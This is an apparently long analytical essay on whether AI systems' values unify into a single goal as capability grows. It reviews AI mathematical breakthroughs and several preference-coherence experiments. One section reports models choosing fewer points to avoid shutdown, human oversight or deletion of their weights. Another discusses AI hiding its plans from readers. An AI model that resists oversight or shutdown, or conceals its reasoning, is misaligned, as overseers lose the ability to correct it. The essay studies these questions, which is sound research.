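This is true of what anyone can know for certain, but experiments may still make one view more probable than the other. And if nobody can say which view is right, nobody is entitled to be confident that an AI's values will merge. Ruthenis mostly used the point to argue that developers should have to show that a larger or modified system is safe before they test it. That may be a good rule when a mistake could kill everyone, but it isn't evidence about how AI will behave. Turner was also worried, and put the chance of a huge catastrophe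 at 5–15%, but he expected dangerous agency to come from the software that people build around models, not from a planner hidden inside them.

### Better experiments on the same systems

Greenblatt thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement, but would have accepted the more modest claim that the apparent good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about much more powerful systems. Greenblatt thought researchers could learn a good deal from current AI, though perhaps more by experimenting on model organisms than by observing ChatGPT. Model organisms are small or simple AI systems that researchers deliberately give a particular property so they can study it.

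An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. People expect a chatbot to help with a recipe whether or not they think a more capable system would merge its values, so seeing it help favours neither view. An experimenter can instead set up a case in which the two views predict different results, for example by giving a small agent conflicting values and the ability to rewrite them. The result could be informative even if the agent were much less capable than a chatbot.

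Greenblatt also questioned whether an AI that is good enough to do research must be capable of secret plotting. A language model writes text in small pieces, each produced by one run through the network, called a forward pass. Greenblatt saw about a 15% chance that AI would be able to automate research and development while its forward passes were still too weak for serious planning. Such an AI would have to plan in writing, where people could read its plans unless it hid them in code. Ruthenis took Greenblatt to mean an AI that could do all research but could not plan, and thought this made no sense. Greenblatt explained that the AI as a whole would plan well, but its planning would be visible.

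Ruthenis eventually conceded that the title might not be the most accurate one. He agreed that present systems provide some information about how training shapes a network, but still held the narrower claim that an AGI need not share the limits of today's models. The concession about training matters for the threshold claim because selection in training is one of the proposed sources of coherence pressure. Researchers can measure whether training merges the values of existing systems, even if those systems never reflect on their values.

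### A limit that Ruthenis named in advance

The 2023 post did offer a way to recognise the dangerous kind of mind without examining its motives. Ruthenis wrote that developers could make language models a thousand times larger under the current training setup without the models acquiring agency or ending the world. But the models would not do anything really interesting either, such as making outstanding discoveries in which they "autonomously invent whole new fields or revolutionize technology". He held that the same properties limited both the danger they posed and their abilities, so removing one limit would also remove the other.

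A little over a year later, in *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) was more specific about the limit. He predicted that no known method of improving AI would lead to AGI. He thought that language models could solve the problems whose solutions were in their training data, plus some very similar ones, and that reports of AI systems innovating on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He did not expect longer chains of reasoning to let AI solve mathematics. If they did, he wrote, this might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

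Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI between January and mid-August that year, and called this weak evidence that discovery was speeding up.

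The Riemann hypothesis was still open at that point. It is a conjecture from 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line, and it has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove it. Claude had, however, raised the share of those zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

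Ruthenis was therefore wrong that language models would not do anything really interesting. The account in *A Bear Case* also looks doubtful, since a proof that nobody had found can't have been in the training data, and a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics is hard to describe as a slight variation on known solutions. Events have moved in the direction that Ruthenis said might invalidate his other predictions, although one proof does not mean that AI has solved all of mathematics.

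The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also unusually good evidence because people had named the problem in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as calling it the challenge people had most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky points out that until then one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. If AI solves ten problems out of a thousand, people mostly hear about those ten. Choosing one problem before anyone knows the results removes this bias.

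Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too low for a weapon but shows that the process might soon get there. His warning is about what AI will be able to do, and it doesn't include a prediction about whether an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis will have one goal or many. A capability milestone can test the threshold claim only if someone has said beforehand what an AI's values should look like when it reaches that milestone. Ruthenis came closer to making such a prediction when he tied discoveries to agency, but an agent can still have many goals.

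### The replies open to a defender

A defender can say that Claude had help. Alpöge, in an account Mowshowitz quotes, says he guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got far ahead of him. But other results involved much less guidance. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about covering every edge of a network exactly twice with closed loops. Someone told the model to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and it had a proof after one hour. According to the same article, Anthropic's model Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture on its own.

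People still chose these problems, and a defender might say that choosing a good problem, rather than solving it, is what takes agency. That reply is testable if the defender agrees that an AI would show agency by choosing its own question and finding an answer that mathematicians value, but not if the defender would discount the result for any human involvement, even switching the machine on.

A defender could also argue that developers no longer use the "current training setup" of 2023, because they now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model gets a reward for reaching a correct answer after a long chain of reasoning. In the discussion under the 2023 post, Ruthenis did allow that a slightly modified language model might no longer be a mere language model, and that step-by-step reasoning might turn one into an agent, though he expected this to take far too much computing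 power. But by 2025 he had listed reinforcement learning in *A Bear Case* among the existing methods that would not lead to AGI, so it is hard to call it a new paradigm now only because it has worked.

A new method also does not necessarily interrupt a trend. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that past paradigm changes let scaling continue after the previous approach had stopped improving with scale. If so, measurements made before a change may still be useful after it.

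If reinforcement learning has turned language models into the kind of mind that the older warnings were about, as the reply about training holds, then experiments on the values of present models are direct evidence about such minds. A defender of that reply can't count the models as such minds because they prove theorems, then dismiss experiments that find no sign of a single goal on the grounds that the models are only language models.

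The best reply may be that no AI has yet invented a whole new field, so Ruthenis's narrower prediction has not failed. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom on an AI's refutation of one of Erdős's conjectures. Bloom attributes such successes to AI's superhuman patience and wide knowledge of existing techniques, which let it keep pursuing paths that people would have dismissed.

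*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* draws a similar distinction, and it predates the 2026 results, so the distinction was not invented to explain them away. The essay predicts that language models could in effect automate formal mathematics without being AGIs, because they can draw on far more knowledge than a person and consider more of it at once. Proving a given statement might then require no new ideas, whereas inventing information theory or quantum mechanics did. The author put the chance that language models already were, or would become, generally intelligent at only about 15%.

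It is not yet clear which side of this line the Riemann proof falls on. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof without an explanatory paper, and that mathematicians were still struggling to understand it a week later. The proof may contain no important new concept, or several that nobody has recognised. A new field also tends to be recognised only after other people have worked in it for years.

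Ruthenis has written that asking an AI to invent a new science would be too demanding a test for AGI, because only a strongly superintelligent system could do it on demand, and by then it would be too late to ask. If nothing less counts against the prediction, it can't be proven wrong until after the danger has arrived, which makes it no more useful than predicting a threshold that comes without warning.

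Readers of *A Bear Case* argued about the same difficulty. One complained that the observations Ruthenis said would change his mind already amounted to AGI, with no intermediate steps. Another defended him, because people had often wrongly thought that a task required general intelligence, as Douglas Hofstadter did with chess. A marker close to AGI avoids this mistake, but the defender admitted that with such a marker we may not see AGI coming until the last moment.

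There are less extreme markers. One sceptic about language models wrote that it would be surprising and alarming if mathematicians began to take concepts directly from a model's reasoning and use them in further theory. Anyone could check this within a few years by reading published mathematics. Language models have also kept failing at simple trick questions even as they have improved at hard tasks. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* suggests that a sudden end to this whole class of failures would be a sign that something had changed in how the models work internally.

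A defender who adopts one of these markers should also say now whether present models have reached it. If they have, a finding that they still keep separate values for separate situations is strong evidence against the idea that this kind of intelligence unifies an agent's goals. If they have not, the finding proves much less, but then a system below the threshold can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Ruthenis's claim that one limit governs both what AI can discover and how dangerous it is would then need a new defence, because AI would have made some of the greatest discoveries in mathematics without becoming the kind of agent he feared.

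## Preference tests in which coherence rises with capability

If language models count as evidence, one of the easiest checks is whether more capable models choose more consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between described outcomes and found that the more capable ones were more consistent. A later experiment had much the same result when models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In both studies, a "preference" is only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, so the results don't depend on whether a model feels anything.

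### Choices between described outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. If a model picked the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for it.

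Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some 9,000. A program chose pairs that seemed close in value or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. The models ranged from ones with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or fewer to GPT-4o and a Llama model with 405 billion.

To find out whether one ranking could explain a model's answers, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value an agent puts on an outcome varies around an average from one occasion to the next. The utility of each outcome o follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

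P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction equals 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the agent picks the horse 84% of the time. If the means were equal, it would pick each option half the time.

The researchers adjusted the means and variances until the predicted percentages matched the observed ones as closely as possible, then tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had not used for fitting. The utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of these pairs for GPT-4o, and in 50.3%, no better than chance, for a program that answered at random.

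### Counting cycles and pricing gambles

The researchers also looked for cycles directly. Suppose a model prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse, a horse to a kayak, and all three to a coffee mug. The four outcomes form four sets of three:

| Outcomes | Choices | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak, parrot, horse | Kayak over parrot, parrot over horse, horse over kayak | Yes |
| Kayak, parrot, mug | Kayak over parrot, parrot over mug, kayak over mug | No |
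| Kayak, horse, mug | Horse over kayak, kayak over mug, horse over mug | No |
| Parrot, horse, mug | Parrot over horse, horse over mug, parrot over mug | No |

The cycle probability is the share of sets that contain a cycle, here one in four. If the model chose the kayak over the horse instead, the share would fall to zero, and the model's choices would fit the ranking kayak, parrot, horse, mug.

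A model that flipped a coin for every pair would also average 25%, because the three choices in a set can come out in eight ways and two of those are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues report about 33% for their random program, so their calculation must differ from this one, perhaps in how it treats ties. They put the largest models below 1%, although the figure they give for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%.

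The stand-in for completeness was a model's average confidence, meaning how far its answers to a typical question leaned one way. This measure is loose because the axiom allows an agent to be indifferent, and because a model that must answer A or B cannot show that it is unable to compare two options, such as the violin and the trip to see a sister.

The test of expected utility used gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose a model's choices give $100 a utility of 0.6 and nothing a utility of −0.4. The gamble should then have a utility of 0.1. If the model's choices between the gamble and other outcomes imply 0.3 instead, the error is 0.2. Other gambles didn't state the probabilities, so the model had to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning,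 weighted by their chances.

The researchers compared all these scores with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Cycle probability (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities on unused pairs | 0.76 |
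| Expected-utility error, probabilities stated | −0.87 |
| Expected-utility error, probabilities not stated | −0.68 |
| Open questions answered with the highest-utility option | 0.87 |

Models with higher MMLU scores were more coherent on every measure. The last row comes from questions with no listed options, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

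### Making models do what they choose

A model that says it would prefer an object, such as a kayak, never receives it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models from ten providers start work on the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose one of two questions and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora, and they fell into ten categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. In another experiment, models chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose.

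A language model may not lose anything by doing a task it ranks lower. But its choice determines what it does next, so the choice is closer to ordinary behaviour than a remark about kayaks is.

Many of these models score near the top of MMLU, so Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several harder tests. The 20 models scored from 12 to 57 on it. On the Quora questions, the logarithm of cycle probability fell as the index rose (r = −0.67). Preference strength, the average distance of a model's choice probabilities from 50%, rose with the index (r = 0.51). Cycles also declined when the index was replaced with any of six other measures, including a science exam and the models' release dates, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.82.

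The experiment compared each question with only nine others, one from each of the other categories. The cycle count therefore covers 2,400 sets of three questions, each set spanning three categories. A low count means that a model's preferences are consistent across categories, for example among explaining a concept, giving relationship advice and recommending a product.

### Position bias

Models often pick an option because of its position in the question. This position bias can produce cycles even when a model's values don't conflict. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the experimenter randomizes the order of each pair. The model's choices will look like coin flips, so about a quarter of the sets of three options will contain a cycle.

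Some of the models in this experiment came close to that. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever came first of two professional tasks by odds of 257 to 1 when it otherwise ranked them equally. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's bias and removed it from their measure of preference strength, but they counted cycles from the raw choices.

They also repeated the cycle analysis without the models whose bias would lead them to pick one position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive. On Quora questions, 14 models remained, and the correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 (p = 0.02). A rank correlation, which depends less on extreme scores, was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25. If capability and cycles were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance 42%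 of the time (p = 0.42).

The trend may still exist in professional tasks despite this result. With 13 models, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation between capability and cycles runs from −0.70 to 0.35, so cycles could fall strongly or rise modestly as capability increases. Five of the seven excluded models scored 24 or lower on the index. Removing them narrowed the range of capability, which tends to weaken a correlation even when the relationship is real.

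The filtered results are weaker, but they are more relevant to the threshold claim. A habit of picking the first option is not one of an agent's values, so losing the habit does not bring the agent any closer to merging those values. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whatever caused it. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the model, since a trader could use a position bias to run a money pump.

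Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias differently, as a sign that a model forced to choose is indifferent between the options. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the fitted utilities much more accurate across many models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation. In its tests on investment portfolios, models chose by position only when the portfolios were the same, and their choices otherwise formed almost no cycles.

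The car example could also reflect a gap in GPT-4o's preferences. A model that was exactly indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100, but one that could not compare the two options might keep answering A. Order can also affect choices between options that a model does not value equally. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on sets of moral dilemmas. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed how a model ranked the moral principles or whether its choices formed a ranking at all. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results still changed in half of its sets. Averaging over both orders can therefore produce a coherent ranking that the model does not follow in either order.

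### What the trend means for the threshold claim

The results rule out the simplest form of the claim, that nothing resembling coherence changes until a model crosses the threshold, because preference coherence rose across a wide range of models that were all supposedly below it. Someone who thinks the threshold comes without warning can reply that the claim was only ever about goal unification. That reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it can't later cite the rise in preference coherence as a sign that unification is coming.

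These studies provide little evidence about a proposed capability threshold unless it falls within the tested range. If the claim is instead that coherence depends on a particular cause, such as self-modification, the studies show that preferences can become more consistent without it, because the models chose between options without rewriting themselves.

The trend fits gradual pressure best, but the support is weak because sceptics such as DragonGod and Turner would expect it too. Suppose a rise in preference coherence is 90% likely if pressure towards unification is growing, and 75% likely if values never merge. The likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, so someone who starts with even odds should move to about 55% confidence in gradual pressure. If nothing changes below the threshold, such a rise might be only 10% likely, which would make the ratio against that view 9.

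Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. More capable models showed a stronger tendency to rank reversals of their strong preferences below reversals of their weak ones. This bears on self-modification, because an agent that merges conflicting values has to overrule some of them. If the answers reflect how a model would act, more capable models may be less willing to make large changes to themselves, though they may still be willing to make small repairs. Answers about hypothetical futures are weak evidence for either conclusion.

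### Better reading, less noise and shared data

The trend could also arise without any pressure toward coherence. The smallest models may have trouble understanding the question or may confuse the two descriptions. Like the preference tests, MMLU requires a model to read options and answer with a letter, so a model that is bad at this will both score poorly on MMLU and look incoherent.

A little algebra shows how large the effect of mistakes can be. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking, A over B over C, but gives the wrong answer for each pair with probability e. A cycle appears if it gets only the comparison of A and C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if it gets that one right and both others wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is:

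P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 10%, 9% of the sets contain a cycle. With an error rate of 1%, about 1% do. The underlying ranking is the same in both cases, so a steep fall in cycles can come entirely from fewer errors. Researchers could test this by giving the same models comparisons with correct answers, such as which of two cities is larger. If cycles disappeared at the same rate in those comparisons, the fall would probably reflect general competence rather than a change in values.

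But random mistakes don't explain all the cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined seven models with openly available weights. If a model with one ranking plus independent noise picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

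Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses one of these three with equal probability:

- Kayak, parrot, horse
- Parrot, horse, kayak
- Horse, kayak, parrot

It will then pick the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over the horse, and the horse over the kayak, each two thirds of the time. Its overall preferences form a cycle even though each ranking behind them is consistent. A mixture of rankings like this often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

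This looks somewhat like shard theory, but the extra rankings need not be values. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 needed about four rankings when asked which of two atomic isotopes decays more slowly. Those rankings are clearly not sets of values, but they could be different ways of guessing. The number also varied with the subject. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes.

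Shared training data is a third explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also have more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. A model that predicts human writing better may reproduce common human priorities more faithfully. Its preferences would then become more consistent because it copies a fairly consistent source, not because inconsistency puts it at a disadvantage.

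Their results on delayed rewards support this. They offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum after a delay of up to five years. The more capable models fitted hyperbolic discounting more closely, as people tend to. This pattern usually leads to reversals. For example, a person takes $1,000 today over $1,100 in a month, but prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. A year later, they want to switch. Exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same fraction every month, avoids these reversals, but it did not fit the more capable models any better. The experiment always offered the smaller sum immediately, so it did not test for reversals directly. But pressure against inconsistency should favour the exponential pattern, while imitation of people should favour the hyperbolic one.

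Developers also train models directly on what to prefer and avoid. Mazeika and colleagues showed how easily this can change a ranking by training a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Wang and colleagues found some preferences, such as an aversion to tedious work, that they doubt developers intended, but they had no models from before this training to compare. Coherence pressure could still contribute, since selection in training is one of its proposed sources, but a trend across finished models cannot separate it from imitation.

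### From a ranking to a goal

Even a perfect ranking would not establish goal unification, because a model could rank 500 outcomes in a questionnaire without a single cycle and still ignore that ranking when it writes code. Mazeika and colleagues put long software logs before their questions, and GPT-4o's ranking barely changed. This shows that its answers are stable when unrelated text comes first, but not that the ranking influences how it handles the software problem in the logs.

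The fitted utilities also don't amount to a simple goal. They consist of two numbers for each of 500 outcomes, and a unified goal is supposed to make such a long list unnecessary. A person with many separate values, such as Turner's lover of dogs and diamonds, could rank the outcomes just as consistently.

To test whether a model's ranking of outcomes governs its behaviour elsewhere, researchers have to use the ranking to predict what the model does in a different situation. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Each model first chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or religions, and the researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities to its choices. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

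Next they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that each task was part of a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was written for. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

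The models could have done better, because simply asking them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The prize also had some effect. When it would benefit a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which no prize was mentioned. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, or training may have taught them to work equally well whoever benefits. But if a habit of steady work overrides the ranking whenever they write an essay, the ranking is not a goal that governs their behaviour in all situations. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and what they refused to do, so rankings seem to carry over to some situations and not others.

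The experiment found a gap in one group of models but did not test whether the gap shrinks as capability rises. Testing the gradual version of the threshold claim requires that measurement. Researchers could fit utilities to a model's choices in one setting, then see how well those utilities predict its decisions in an unrelated setting, such as dividing limited computing time between projects that serve different ends. For comparison, they would also fit utilities directly to the decisions in the second setting.

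Suppose the second set of utilities predicts 95% of new decisions in its own setting. If the first set also predicts 95% of them, one ranking covers both settings. If it predicts 50%, it does no better than chance, so the first ranking doesn't help predict choices in the second setting. If it predicts 77%, it achieves 60% of the possible improvement on chance, since (77 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.6. If pressure towards unification is growing, this share should rise from weaker models to stronger ones, even for choices that developers never trained directly. Cycle counts could fall to zero while the share stayed flat. A low cycle count doesn't establish that preferences are consistent either, because it depends on how demanding the questions are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which uses graded statements, finds inconsistencies that ordinary paired choices miss.

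## A stricter preference test in which larger models are not more coherent

More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences when researchers asked them to choose between outcomes from a fixed list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar changed the outcomes slightly and found no such trend with model size. An agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A, written A+, to B. If it picks B over A+, its preferences form a cycle, because it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. A test that uses a fixed list can't detect this cycle unless the list contains both versions of A.

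### Ladders of seven statements

*Incoherent Values?* takes 146 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven statements. One ladder has "A human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle. Its bottom rung is ten minutes of a faint flicker of contentment, and its top rung is ten minutes of happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. After vetting, 100 ladders remained.

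The models then chose between each rung and 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They answered each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. A full run on one model took about 420,000 answers.

For each ladder and alternative, the percentages of answers that favoured each rung form a curve with seven points. The curve passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

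Here are two possible curves:

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% | Pass |
| Second curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% | Fail |

In the second curve, the model chose rung 4 in 10 of 20 answers and rung 5 in 9. The whole curve fails because of that one-answer difference. A model's strict monotonicity score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

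Ajayi and colleagues also used two looser measures. The first is how closely the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls matches the data, where 1 is a perfect match. The second is the percentage of curves with a statistically significant overall rise, even if they dip along the way. The table gives each result first without reasoning and then with reasoning, where the model works through the question in writing before it answers.

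| Model | Strict score | Fit of a one-way curve | Significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 0.853 → 0.928 | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 0.932 → 0.962 | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% → 58.6% | 0.880 → 0.914 | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 0.965 → 0.958 | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 0.957 → 0.955 | 79.1% → 75.8% |
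| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 0.930 → 0.955 | 63.5% → 58.0% |

Mini is smaller than Standard but had a higher strict score both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning beat Standard without it. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, two small models with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, had the lowest score, 10.1%, although 87.4% of its curves rose significantly. Its strict score may not be comparable with the others, because the researchers read its choices from its internal probabilities instead of from 20 answers. Exact ties, which count as a pass, may be rarer with that method.

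### What a failed curve shows

A curve fails the strict test if it dips at any of its six steps, so even occasional dips lower the score a lot. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a dip, only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of curves would pass. If dips are independent and equally likely at every step, the 41.3% for GPT-5.4 Standard corresponds to dips at about 14% of steps, and the 80.1% for Opus 4.6 to dips at about 4%.

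A dip also does not necessarily produce a cycle. If a model picks rung 4 over the alligator 90% of the time and rung 5 over it 85% of the time, it usually prefers both rungs to the alligator, and a trader could not run a money pump on those preferences.

However, a completely flat curve passes the strict test. Since the researchers presented the options in both orders, a model that always answered "A" would choose every rung exactly half the time and get a perfect strict score without having any preferences. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, which may explain why it had both the highest strict score and the lowest percentage of significant rises. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of logical reasoning, where a model can get a perfect coherence score by giving a statement and its negation the same low probability.

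The vetting of the ladders has weaknesses too. People reviewed the ladders and marked 35 for revision, but the researchers used another AI model, GPT-5.5, to decide which to keep. A ladder passed the first two checks if GPT-5.5 chose the higher rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven rungs in the intended order. The third check used GPT-5.5 to look for steps that changed something other than the intended property. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed this check, and 22 failed. The researchers treated the other 115 as inconclusive and kept those that passed the first two checks. Some dips may therefore come from badly written steps.

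The tested models' own answers are better evidence for the ladders' order. When they chose directly between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model that fails the strict test is usually contradicting an order it accepts in direct comparisons. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, chose the happiest rung over the alligator less often than it chose the next rung down over the alligator.

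### Size as a stand-in for capability

The evidence against a trend with size comes mostly from three GPT-5.4 models, which may differ in more than size. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. If so, the comparison mixes the effects of size and distillation.

Reasoning complicates the comparison further because it can make a model more capable without making it larger. Suppose a hard exam ranks the three GPT-5.4 models with reasoning above the same three without it, and ranks larger models higher within each group. The rank correlation between exam results and strict scores would then be 0.89. The correlation between model size and strict scores for the same six results is only 0.24. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) still holds that coherence improves with scale, and cites the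 ladder test as evidence of incoherence that reasoning reduces. That position is easier to defend if "scale" means capability than if it means parameter count.

Which of the three models is the most coherent depends on the measure. Without reasoning, the models' accuracy in comparing two rungs of one ladder rose with size, from 95.8% for Nano to 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for Standard. The percentage of significantly rising curves fell with size, so Nano scored highest on that measure, and Mini had the highest strict score.

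### A game with threats and rewards

Many of the flat curves that pass the ladder test would fail another test. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also had a bad consequence for the model: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, a shutdown, or a risk of its weights being deleted. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the size of the consequence from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

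In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the size of the consequence had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the three points when the risk of deletion was low and switched when the risk reached about 50%. But Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 combinations as meaningfully coherent, because they also required at least a medium-sized effect and either a smooth change or one clean switch. They classed another 17 as weak trade-offs and 26 as showing no trade-off.

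Newer models did not consistently respond more than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded significantly in all six scenarios and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none, but GPT-4o responded significantly in all six and its successor GPT-5 in only four. One of GPT-5's four effects had a range of only six percentage points.

The classification is a poor guide to whether a model's goals are unified. The prompt told each model that its goal was to maximise points. An agent that cared only about points would choose 3 every time, and the researchers would class it as showing no trade-off in any scenario. The same unvarying behaviour would get a perfect strict score in the ladder test.

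A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing for a single goal. The models might have avoided deletion or shutdown only because either would stop them earning points later, so the researchers told them this was the final round. A model that cared only about points should then have accepted any consequence, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and GPT-4o began avoiding oversight at a lower level than before.

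GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which Mikaelson and colleagues took as partial support for the idea that the model was protecting future points. But this run had only 10 answers per level, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample alone could explain the lost significance.

### One pair of models, two trends

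Even a single experiment can produce opposite trends. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster scored 12 models on six axioms, using choices between investment portfolios. Two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, included models of different sizes from the same generation. Three of the axioms give these results, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Axiom | Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | Qwen 3, 8B → 14B |
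|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.957 → 0.983 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 → 0.269 | 0.014 → 0.001 |
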